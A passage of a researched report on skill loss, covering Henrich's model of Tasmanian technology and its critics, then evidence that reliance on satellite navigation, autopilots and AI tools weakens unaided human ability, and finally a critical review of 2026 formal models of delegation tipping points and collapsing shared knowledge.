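Average skill holds steady when this equals zero. Dividing by b and rearranging gives ln N = a/b − 0.577, so the break-even number of learners is N = exp(a/b − 0.577), where exp is the inverse of the natural logarithm. A skill with a ratio a/b of 8 needs about 1,670 learners, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the required number by about 2.7.

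Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gives the example of an archery grandmaster who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. In this example, a is 120 and b is 20, so a/b is 6 and the break-even class has about 230 students. According to the formula, the best of the 1,000 would score about 180 on average and could take over as a better grandmaster. In a class of ten, the best would score only about 88. If that student taught the next ten, the best of them would score about 25, roughly what an ordinary graduate of the original class scored.

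### Did the Tasmanians lose useful skills?

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and multipronged fishing spears. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Within another 500 years or so, bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones disappeared too, although one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier ones came from the guts of seals that people had butchered.

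Henrich estimates that about 800 of roughly 4,000 Tasmanians were potential learners of a given skill. By his formula, a skill with a ratio of 8 would slowly improve among 4,000 learners but decay among 800, while a skill with a ratio of 7 would improve in both groups. If bone tools were harder to learn to make than stone tools, the model can explain why bone tools disappeared in Tasmania while stone tools became finer.

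The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argued that the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for their tasks, and that people more often lose skills because they change their technology or their way of getting food than because they run short of experts. In reply, Henrich compared the most complex food-getting tools of different foraging societies and adjusted for climate. Tasmania scored 7, compared with about 27 expected for its climate. He added that someone who has never seen a boomerang thrown can't know how hard the skill would be to learn or whether it would be worth the effort. People might therefore fail to revive a useful skill without ever deciding against it.

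Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that there was a loss for the model to explain. Bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making more difficult things, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts, but he accepts that Tasmanians may never have had some of the tools on his list.

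Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everyone copies the best person, because children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had shown that if some learners copy their parents and the rest copy the expert, skill changes more slowly but the break-even number stays the same. However, Vaesen and colleagues found no link between population and skill in simulations where everyone copies only a parent. The effect of population also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population matters much less if complexity depends on how a tool's parts affect one another.

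Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues identified eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, and only two supported the model's prediction. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food seems to predict toolkits better than population density does.

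An experiment with paper planes also contradicted the model. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. Anyone can improve a paper plane by trial and error, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about skills that take years to learn. Tasmania is also not good evidence that a society can forget something useful, because the most certain loss there is a tool that was easy to make.

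### When only the practitioners disappear

Convenience technologies can reduce the number of people who practise a skill even when the population does not shrink. Henrich stresses that N is the pool of learners in contact with one another, which can be much smaller than the population. His formula might therefore apply to a country of 60 million people in which only a few hundred still learn to do something by hand. This is an inference from his model, which he built to explain isolated populations, not the spread of convenience technologies.

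Suppose that 100,000 people learn a craft with a ratio of 8, until a machine makes most of them unnecessary. The break-even number is about 1,670, so the craft could hold steady after losing 98 per cent of its learners, but would decay if it lost 99 per cent. If the model is right, a society could abandon a skill almost completely before the remaining practitioners started getting worse at it. The skill would then decline over generations, and few people would notice, because hardly anyone would still need the practitioners' work.

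The real threshold could be much lower than the formula predicts. Those who keep up an old craft are often specialists or keen amateurs, who may practise far more than the ordinary users they replaced. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation can make a society's skills more complex even though fewer people learn each one. Films and books also let people learn from an expert who died long ago, which the model doesn't allow for. But practitioners who never meet can't easily share what they know, so the effective pool may be smaller than the total number of practitioners.

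### Getting a skill back

The US Navy gave up the skill of celestial navigation and restored it within 20 years. Before satellite navigation, officers used this skill to find a ship's position. They measured the height of the sun or a star above the horizon with a sextant, noted the exact time and worked through printed tables. The Naval Academy dropped its requirement for detailed training in 1998, by which time satellite navigation was easier and much more accurate. The Navy ended its remaining training in 2006, but officers came to worry that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. Training returned for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, at first with only about three hours of lessons.

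Celestial navigation was easy for the US Navy to restore because many older officers had learned it before 1998, and the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it. Manuals still existed, and the American and British governments still published new tables of the positions of the sun and stars every year. A ship needs only a few people who can use a sextant, and in an emergency they can tolerate an error of a mile or two. Because the Navy wanted the skill only as a backup, it could keep using satellites while its officers learned.

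Without experienced teachers, people may recover a skill more slowly and less completely. In 1912, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described how people in the Banks Islands, in the south-west Pacific, had lost the skill of making canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island had gradually begun to make them again, but the new canoes were cruder and could not travel beyond the local islands. Henrich, who retells the story, admits that Rivers's evidence is not very detailed. Still, neither canoe-making nor Fogbank belongs on the last step of the reversibility scale, because people worked out at least part of what they had lost.

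Recovery would take much longer if a society needed many practitioners and had few teachers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country needs 100,000 people with a skill that takes five years to learn, and only 100 people still have it. If each of them trains three apprentices at a time, every apprentice goes on to teach, and nobody retires, the number quadruples every five years and passes 100,000 after 25 years. If 10,000 people still had the skill, it would take ten years.

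Those calculations assume that the country can wait. The Navy could wait because its satellites were still working. If a society began retraining only after the convenient technology had failed, it would need its few remaining experts to do the work and teach at the same time.

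## Do people lose abilities when AI does the work?

Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. In several experiments, people who had used AI did worse without it than people who had not. But these experiments lasted minutes or months, and researchers rarely tested the same people again later, so they are better evidence about the first days without AI than about permanent loss.

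### Satellite navigation and autopilots

Researchers had already looked for deskilling among drivers who use satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 young drivers in Montreal on virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with landmarks in the distance. Players saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which of each pair hid an object. Some memorised a turn to make at each landmark, while others learned where the objects were. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that a memorised turn led to the wrong path but knowing where the objects were still worked.

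Drivers who had used satellite navigation more over their lives tended to do slightly worse on several measures, with correlations of around −0.2 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). That comparison can't show whether the devices weakened people's memory or people with weak memories used the devices more. A follow-up about three years later could help, but it was unplanned and included only 13 of the 50 drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime tended to decline more on one maze score, with a correlation of −0.68.

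*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) later used that figure to help fit a mathematical model of skill loss, but it comes from only 13 people, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. Eight of the eleven scores showed no clear link with hours of use. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that the devices caused the decline, because heavy users had not rated their own sense of direction any lower than others. However, in the full group of 50, people who rated their sense of direction highly did worse on that same maze score, so the ratings are a poor guide to ability. Four years later, *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) still found little research on how the devices affect people's ability to navigate without them.

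Pilots who rely on autopilot seem to keep their physical skills better than their mental ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with all the flying aids off, but most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand.

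The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. Only one got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and disabled the usual warnings. Twelve of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct.

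Casner and colleagues tested these pilots only once, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. But the pattern matches that of a 1971 experiment, in which people who had learned to fly on instruments stopped flying for four months. By the end, their mental skills had deteriorated, but their control of the aircraft had not.

Paying attention may protect a skill even when a machine does the work. While the 747 pilots flew, an experimenter asked them every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, perhaps because on ordinary flights they had stopped following what the flight computer was doing. But inattentive pilots might make more errors even if they had never used a flight computer.

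Practice doesn't always help. Pilots who had practised recognising puzzling instrument readings in training did no better with faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one.

### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often doctors found adenomas without AI after four Polish clinics introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool was available only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was introduced.

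*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results for 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, that rate fell by about a fifth, to 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the tool. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

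The patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers may not have adjusted for every difference. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect that rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. A heavier workload, for example, might have had the same effect.

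A plausible mechanism is that a doctor who gets used to waiting for an AI tool to mark growths might search less actively on a day without it. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes travelled over less of the screen when an AI tool was marking growths for them.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. The 13 doctors in their study did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a growth at least five millimetres across, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

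| | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | not compared here | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in the less experienced group between the first and last phases. AI had helped these doctors while they used it, but afterwards they returned to roughly their starting point. Some did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so their individual results are unreliable. The Norwegian figures are consistent with a modest loss but fit poorly with one as large as the Polish average.

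Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Something other than AI may instead have caused the Polish fall. A Japanese group that followed doctors for three years after AI arrived also found no fall in their unaided detection rates, although improvement with experience may have hidden a loss.

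There is little evidence of lasting harm to doctors. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Still, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77 per cent of doctors and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

A loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against the tool's benefits. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Budzyń and colleagues say such trials may exaggerate the benefit, because some doctors in the comparison groups may have got worse at working without AI. Even if the benefit is real, patients whose doctors had come to rely on the tool would lose out when it was unavailable.

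### Learning with an assistant

Students who use AI may never acquire a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions and then took exams without help. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version their teachers had helped design, which gave hints but not the answer, and others with only their books and notes.

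Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, and did about as well as them in the exam. The hints removed most or all of the harm, but pupils did not learn more than they would have from their books. The exams covered what pupils had just practised, so they measured how much pupils had learned from the practice, not whether they had lost mathematics they already knew.

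People can also learn more with hints from AI than with no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who could read help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those without help improved by less than 2 per cent. ChatGPT had written the help in advance, so learners could not get it to do all their work.

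Professionals face the same problem when they learn something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to do a basic task with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that they had not used before. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a random half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Lenharo notes that the gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code.

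Programmers need that skill to check what an AI system writes. Some participants with the assistant still learned well. Those who asked it to explain ideas tended to score much higher than those who had it write everything, but people chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, and this makes an unfavourable result somewhat more credible. However, the quiz came straight after a short task, and an engineer who kept using the library for months might catch up.

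A longer study followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a tool for building web pages. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. However, the students were not randomly assigned to use more or less AI, so those who were already struggling may have asked it for more help.

People may also become less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026), posted before peer review, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better while they had AI, but once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had not used it. The paper suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers, so they would get less practice working through difficulties, which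 they need in order to learn.

Some of that effect could come from disappointment at losing help, which might wear off. For example, a person whose calculator has just been taken away may not feel like doing long division. To separate disappointment from lost ability, researchers could withdraw other kinds of help in the same way, or test people again a week later.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. ChatGPT users showed the least brain engagement, and most had trouble quoting from an essay they had just written. But only 18 people returned for the last session, when some swapped tools. Lower brain activity during an easier task also does not show that anyone has lost an ability.

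Experienced workers sometimes report that AI has extended what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 37 per cent described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. Microsoft sells AI tools, and the survey did not test what these developers could do without them. Someone can work in an unfamiliar programming language with AI for months and still be unable to write code in that language alone.

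How much a lost skill matters depends partly on how reliable the tool is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people who get slower at mental arithmetic can usually trust a calculator. They worry more about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people use them for reasoning, writing and judgment, and the models still make mistakes. They call the loss of skills across these areas broad deskilling. The experiments so far provide little evidence for it, since they mostly test people on the kind of task they had just used AI for. Nobody has shown, for example, that programmers who let AI write their code become worse at judging a political argument.

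### When people have to work without AI

Many people now use AI. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, 84 per cent of developers said they used AI tools in their work or planned to. The same year, the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that 92 per cent of undergraduates used AI in some form, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many people depend on AI.

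An early test came in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 users, Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting round the block also rose in Italy.

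*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a later analysis by the same researchers, which covered 36,000 users and had different results. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers were slightly slower at routine tasks. By this report's definition, the less experienced programmers were not dependent on ChatGPT, because losing it made them better off.

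The ban is weak evidence about programmers today. ChatGPT had existed for only four months, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it, and it was much worse at programming than current systems. Some of the Italians in the comparison probably kept using it with tools that bypassed the block.

Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had relied on an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade, far longer than anyone has relied on ChatGPT. Lenharo reports that when their firm took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. The study covered only one group of accountants.

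By 2026, researchers were having trouble getting programmers to work without AI, even for pay. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had run a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. It randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took 19 per cent longer. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

METR then started a larger trial, but announced in February 2026 that it would have to change the design. More programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If they held back the tasks where AI would save them the most time, the trial would underestimate how much time AI saves.

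METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. More importantly, the refusals are evidence that fewer programmers want to work without AI, but they do not show that any have lost the ability to. The earlier trial also suggests that people can become attached to AI without gaining as much from it as they think.

When a company withdraws one model, users can usually switch to another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after complaints. By the time OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it each day, according to the company. The complaints show how fond people can become of one product, but everyone who lost GPT-4o could still use newer models.

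An outage is a better test, because users lose the service without warning. Researchers could compare what programmers finish during an outage with what they finish at the same hour in other weeks. Nobody seems to have published such measurements for the 2026 outages. Even a good comparison would have limits, because someone who expects the service back by the afternoon can put off the hard tasks.

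### Recovery, and people who never learned

Nobody has properly measured how quickly people regain an ability after they stop using AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy study comes closest, but it combined all of each group's examinations from the final phase. Suppose a doctor normally finds growths in 30 per cent of examinations, drops to 24 per cent for the first 20 after losing the tool, and then recovers. Over 100 examinations, the average would be 28.8 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from no loss. To measure recovery, researchers would need to test the same people several times after they stop using AI, ideally alongside people who never used it.

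If doctors regained their skills quickly, deskilling would be much less serious for a hospital that loses its AI for a month. Quick recovery would help less during a sudden failure, when doctors have to treat patients before they have had time to practise. Researchers would therefore need to measure both how far performance falls at first and how long it takes to recover.

Researchers know even less about people who have never worked without AI. The 747 pilots had all learned to fly without modern automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to pilots who get less training in flying without it. The Polish doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, had also learned their skills without AI. People who lose a skill through disuse can probably relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, but someone who never learned the skill because they always had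 AI would not have that advantage.

There is a little evidence that AI can help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. It is still a reason not to assume that everyone who learns with AI will learn less.

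Records of how people use AI can't settle whether people lose abilities when AI does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that these records come mostly from people who already have the relevant skills, and that they don't show whether anyone is learning. Experiments do measure learning, but mostly among students and novices, and researchers seldom follow participants into their careers.

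Any damage to training would also take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that a programmer who started work in 2025 would begin doing senior work between 2030 and 2035. It warns that AI is taking over the simple tasks beginners used to learn from, and that employers may hire fewer beginners as a result. If so, a shortage of people who can check difficult code might appear only after many of their potential teachers had retired.

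Researchers could start following beginners now by randomly assigning some classes or training programmes to use less AI for the first year or two. But they would need people willing to go without it, and METR has already found them hard to recruit.

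## Do formal models show a point of no return?

No experiment has lasted long enough to show where decades of reliance on AI would lead, so some researchers have built mathematical models. Three models from 2026 describe how a society could get stuck. Two of them have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves on its own to a different stable state. A canoe, for example, is stable both upright and capsized. It rights itself after a small lean, but after a large one it rolls over and stays there. Someone can still turn it upright again, so a tipping point is not necessarily a point of no return.

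### Skill and delegation

Park and colleagues model a society with two quantities that change over time. H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full expertise), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. In each unit of time:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The other symbols are:

- K, the AI's capability, where 1 equals a human expert;
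- α, how fast people learn from practice (0.05 in most of the simulations);
- β, how fast they forget what they delegate (0.03);
- ε, a small constant that lets people relearn a skill even from nothing (0.01);
- γ, how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's ability and their own (0.5);
- δ, how strongly they copy other people (0.5);
- D̄, the average delegation of those other people.

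In the equation, learning raises H and forgetting lowers it. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn slowly when they know very little or are close to mastery. If H is 0.8 and people delegate 10 per cent of their tasks, learning adds 0.0073 to H in one unit of time and forgetting subtracts 0.0024, so they improve. If they delegate half, learning adds 0.0041 and forgetting subtracts 0.012, so they get worse.

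For any K below 1, a society can settle in either of two stable states, depending on where it starts. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), or delegate everything and can do nothing themselves (H = 0, D = 1). Delegation rises when γ(K − H) + δD̄ is positive and falls when it is negative. Suppose K is 0.9 and everyone in a society is alike. If they start with H at 0.95 and D at 0.02, the sum is −0.015, so delegation falls and they move towards independence. If they have the same AI but start with H at 0.8 and D at 0.1, the sum is +0.1, so delegation rises and they end up dependent.

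Park and colleagues put the tipping point at a K of about 0.85, based on simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation and an AI that could do 70 per cent of tasks. In the equations alone, the independent state stays stable until K reaches 1. In the simulations, H stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.9. H still fell most steeply at a K between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers changed the rates of learning, forgetting and copying.

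Everyone in these simulations started with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse below K = 1 to random fluctuations, but at K = 0.9 the equations lead from this starting point to dependence even without randomness. More skilled people who delegated less would tip at a higher K. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends at least as much on the simulated people as on AI.

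### Could people in this model recover?

Park and colleagues call the dependent state practically irreversible. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They also estimate that if AI disappeared, H would take about 2,000 time units to rise from 0 to 0.5.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. When D is 0 the forgetting term vanishes, and the time H takes to rise from 0 to 0.5 is exactly:

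ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, or 92 units when α is 0.05. The estimate of 2,000 equals 100/α, which is how long H would take to reach 1, rather than 0.5, if learning stayed as slow as it is at the start. But learning speeds up, and by the time H reaches 0.5 it is about 25 times as fast as at the start. A separate analysis in the paper puts recovery at 77.8 units, which matches what the equation gives for a climb from 0.01 to 0.5.

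Losing the skill takes longer than regaining it. Under complete delegation, H takes about 146 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01, and about 105 to climb back once delegation stops. The model does not specify the length of a unit. If a unit is a week, the 92 units come to less than two years, and if it is a month, to less than eight.

Reducing the relearning constant ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only double the time needed to climb from 0 to 0.5. Recovery is impossible only if ε and H are both exactly zero, as they might be in a society with no practitioners, teachers or usable records.

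People stay dependent in this model because they keep delegating. While a capable AI is available and their own skill is low, the equation for D pushes delegation towards 100 per cent, so they never get the practice that would restore their skill. But at the usual values of α and β, skill grows from a low level whenever people delegate less than 62.5 per cent of their tasks. A society that could hold delegation below that share would recover without giving up its AI. The model therefore does not show that the dependence is irreversible. The dependence belongs on the second step of the reversibility scale, where only coordinated action can reverse it.

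### How well does the model fit the evidence?

For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate, β, that reproduced a single reported loss of skill, so a good fit was guaranteed. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a β of about 0.02 a week. At that rate, doctors would lose about 95 per cent of their unaided skill in three years, but the Japanese group that followed doctors for three years found no decline.

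Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. Each country's internet adoption stands in for D. They report that a model with three parameters explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. Two simpler models fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters. On the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard measure that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better, the three-parameter model scored 521, compared with 547 and 541 for the other two.

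This comparison probably favours the three-parameter model. Its parameters are the same for every country, so they can't explain why Indonesia starts far below Finland, and each country's starting score presumably came from the data. BIC penalises the 16-parameter model for having such a number for each country. Each extra parameter adds about 4.6 to the BIC, so counting 15 starting values would raise the three-parameter model's BIC from 521 to about 590, although fitting those values freely would offset some of the increase.

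Other causes could explain the fall in scores. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so about 60 per cent of the fall came in the four years that included the pandemic. Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much of their mathematics pupils delegate.

Even a perfect fit would provide little evidence of a tipping point, because the test used only the equation for H, and the tipping point also depends on the equation for D. The fitted rates also do not match the claim about a decade of delegation. If they are annual rates, ten years of complete delegation would reduce capability by only about 4 per cent, though recovery from zero would take about 350 years. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

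By their measure, AI passed that threshold years ago. They estimate K by dividing an AI system's score by a human expert's score on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, averages 0.86. A critic's lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83. GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. When K is 0.95, people in the simulation end with an H of 0.045.

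Nobody has reported a loss on that scale among working professionals. Perhaps the tests overstate what AI can do at work, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, or people have been slower to delegate than the model assumes. The collapse might also take longer than three and a half years. Any of these could reconcile the model with the lack of reported losses, but would also make a score of 0.85 on these tests less useful as a warning.

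### Practice days and AI failures

The simulations also tested two ways to preserve skill when K is 0.9. Making people do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI raised their final H from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but people still lost more than 60 per cent of the capability they started with. They finished above 0.5 only when they had to do 40 per cent of tasks themselves.

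People also kept more skill when the AI sometimes failed. They ended with an H of 0.127 when it never failed and 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. This is nearly the same as the finding on compulsory practice, because a failure in the model is a step in which everyone has to practise. The simulations of compulsory practice already included failures 5 per cent of the time, so the 20 per cent rule also left people without AI for roughly a quarter of the time.

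The model leaves out the harm that failures do to people who need the service at that moment, such as a patient in the middle of an examination, so it gives no reason to prefer failures to scheduled practice. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly by hand when their workload is low.

Delegating one skill could also free time to improve another. Park and colleagues modeled people with two skills and limited time. When AI could do only one of them, people who put all the time they saved into the other ended up slightly more capable overall. When AI was good at both, people lost both. This assumes that people delegate whatever AI does better, which is not always true. For example, people still learn chess, even though chess programs have been stronger than the best players for decades.

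### How good advice could starve shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model the loss of shared knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, as well as knowledge of her patient. When she works hard on a difficult case, she learns about both. Learning about the patient helps her directly. What she learns about the disease adds a little to what all doctors know, but she gains almost nothing from that contribution, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. If AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to make the effort, and other doctors lose her contribution.

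The model measures shared knowledge by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. Each generation inherits X, adds to it through its own effort, and loses some of it because the world changes. In simplified notation:

next X = 1 / (v + 1/(X + c))

Here c is what everyone's effort adds, and v is how much the facts change from one generation to the next. As an invented example, suppose v is 0.05, X is 4 and c is 1. Then the next X is also 4, and people's estimates of the general facts are within one unit of the truth 95 per cent of the time. If AI advice halves effort, c falls to 0.5 and the next X is 3.67. A doctor who understands the disease less well also gains less from studying her patient, so the next generation makes even less effort and c falls again.

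Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, called the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice reduces shared knowledge, but the decline always levels off while some of it remains.

If the elasticity is above 4, shared knowledge can have two stable states, a high one and zero, with a threshold between them. More accurate advice raises the threshold and lowers the high state until they meet. Above the accuracy at which they meet, shared knowledge falls towards zero from any starting level. The AI's advice about individual patients stays just as accurate, but it becomes worthless because the model assumes that nobody can use it without general knowledge.

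When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks with the square of X, while the reward for effort shrinks only with the square root of X. The effort supplied therefore falls faster than the effort needed only if its elasticity with respect to the reward is above 4. This threshold follows from the model's assumptions about errors and payoffs, and would probably be different under other assumptions.

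Unlike the model of skill and delegation, this one can have a point of no return. A society whose effort is this elastic has a threshold below which knowledge declines even without AI. If knowledge falls below that threshold, a complete ban on AI advice would not restore it, because too little remains to make effort worthwhile.

The same mathematics implies that a society starting with very little shared knowledge could never have built up more. Yet people did, in medicine and most other fields. Either their effort was less elastic than the collapse requires, or the basic model leaves out some of their sources of knowledge or reasons to learn.

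### Limiting accuracy or pooling knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues find that people benefit from more accurate advice up to a point, beyond which the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gain. They therefore consider letting a regulator add random errors to an AI system's recommendations. If shared knowledge were already low, the regulator would withhold all advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then allow advice only up to the most beneficial level of accuracy. This works only if knowledge is still above the threshold that applies without AI.

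In a very large community where collapse is possible, the most beneficial accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the accuracy at which shared knowledge collapses. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the best policy stays short of this tipping point, but a regulator who did not know exactly where it was could easily overshoot it.

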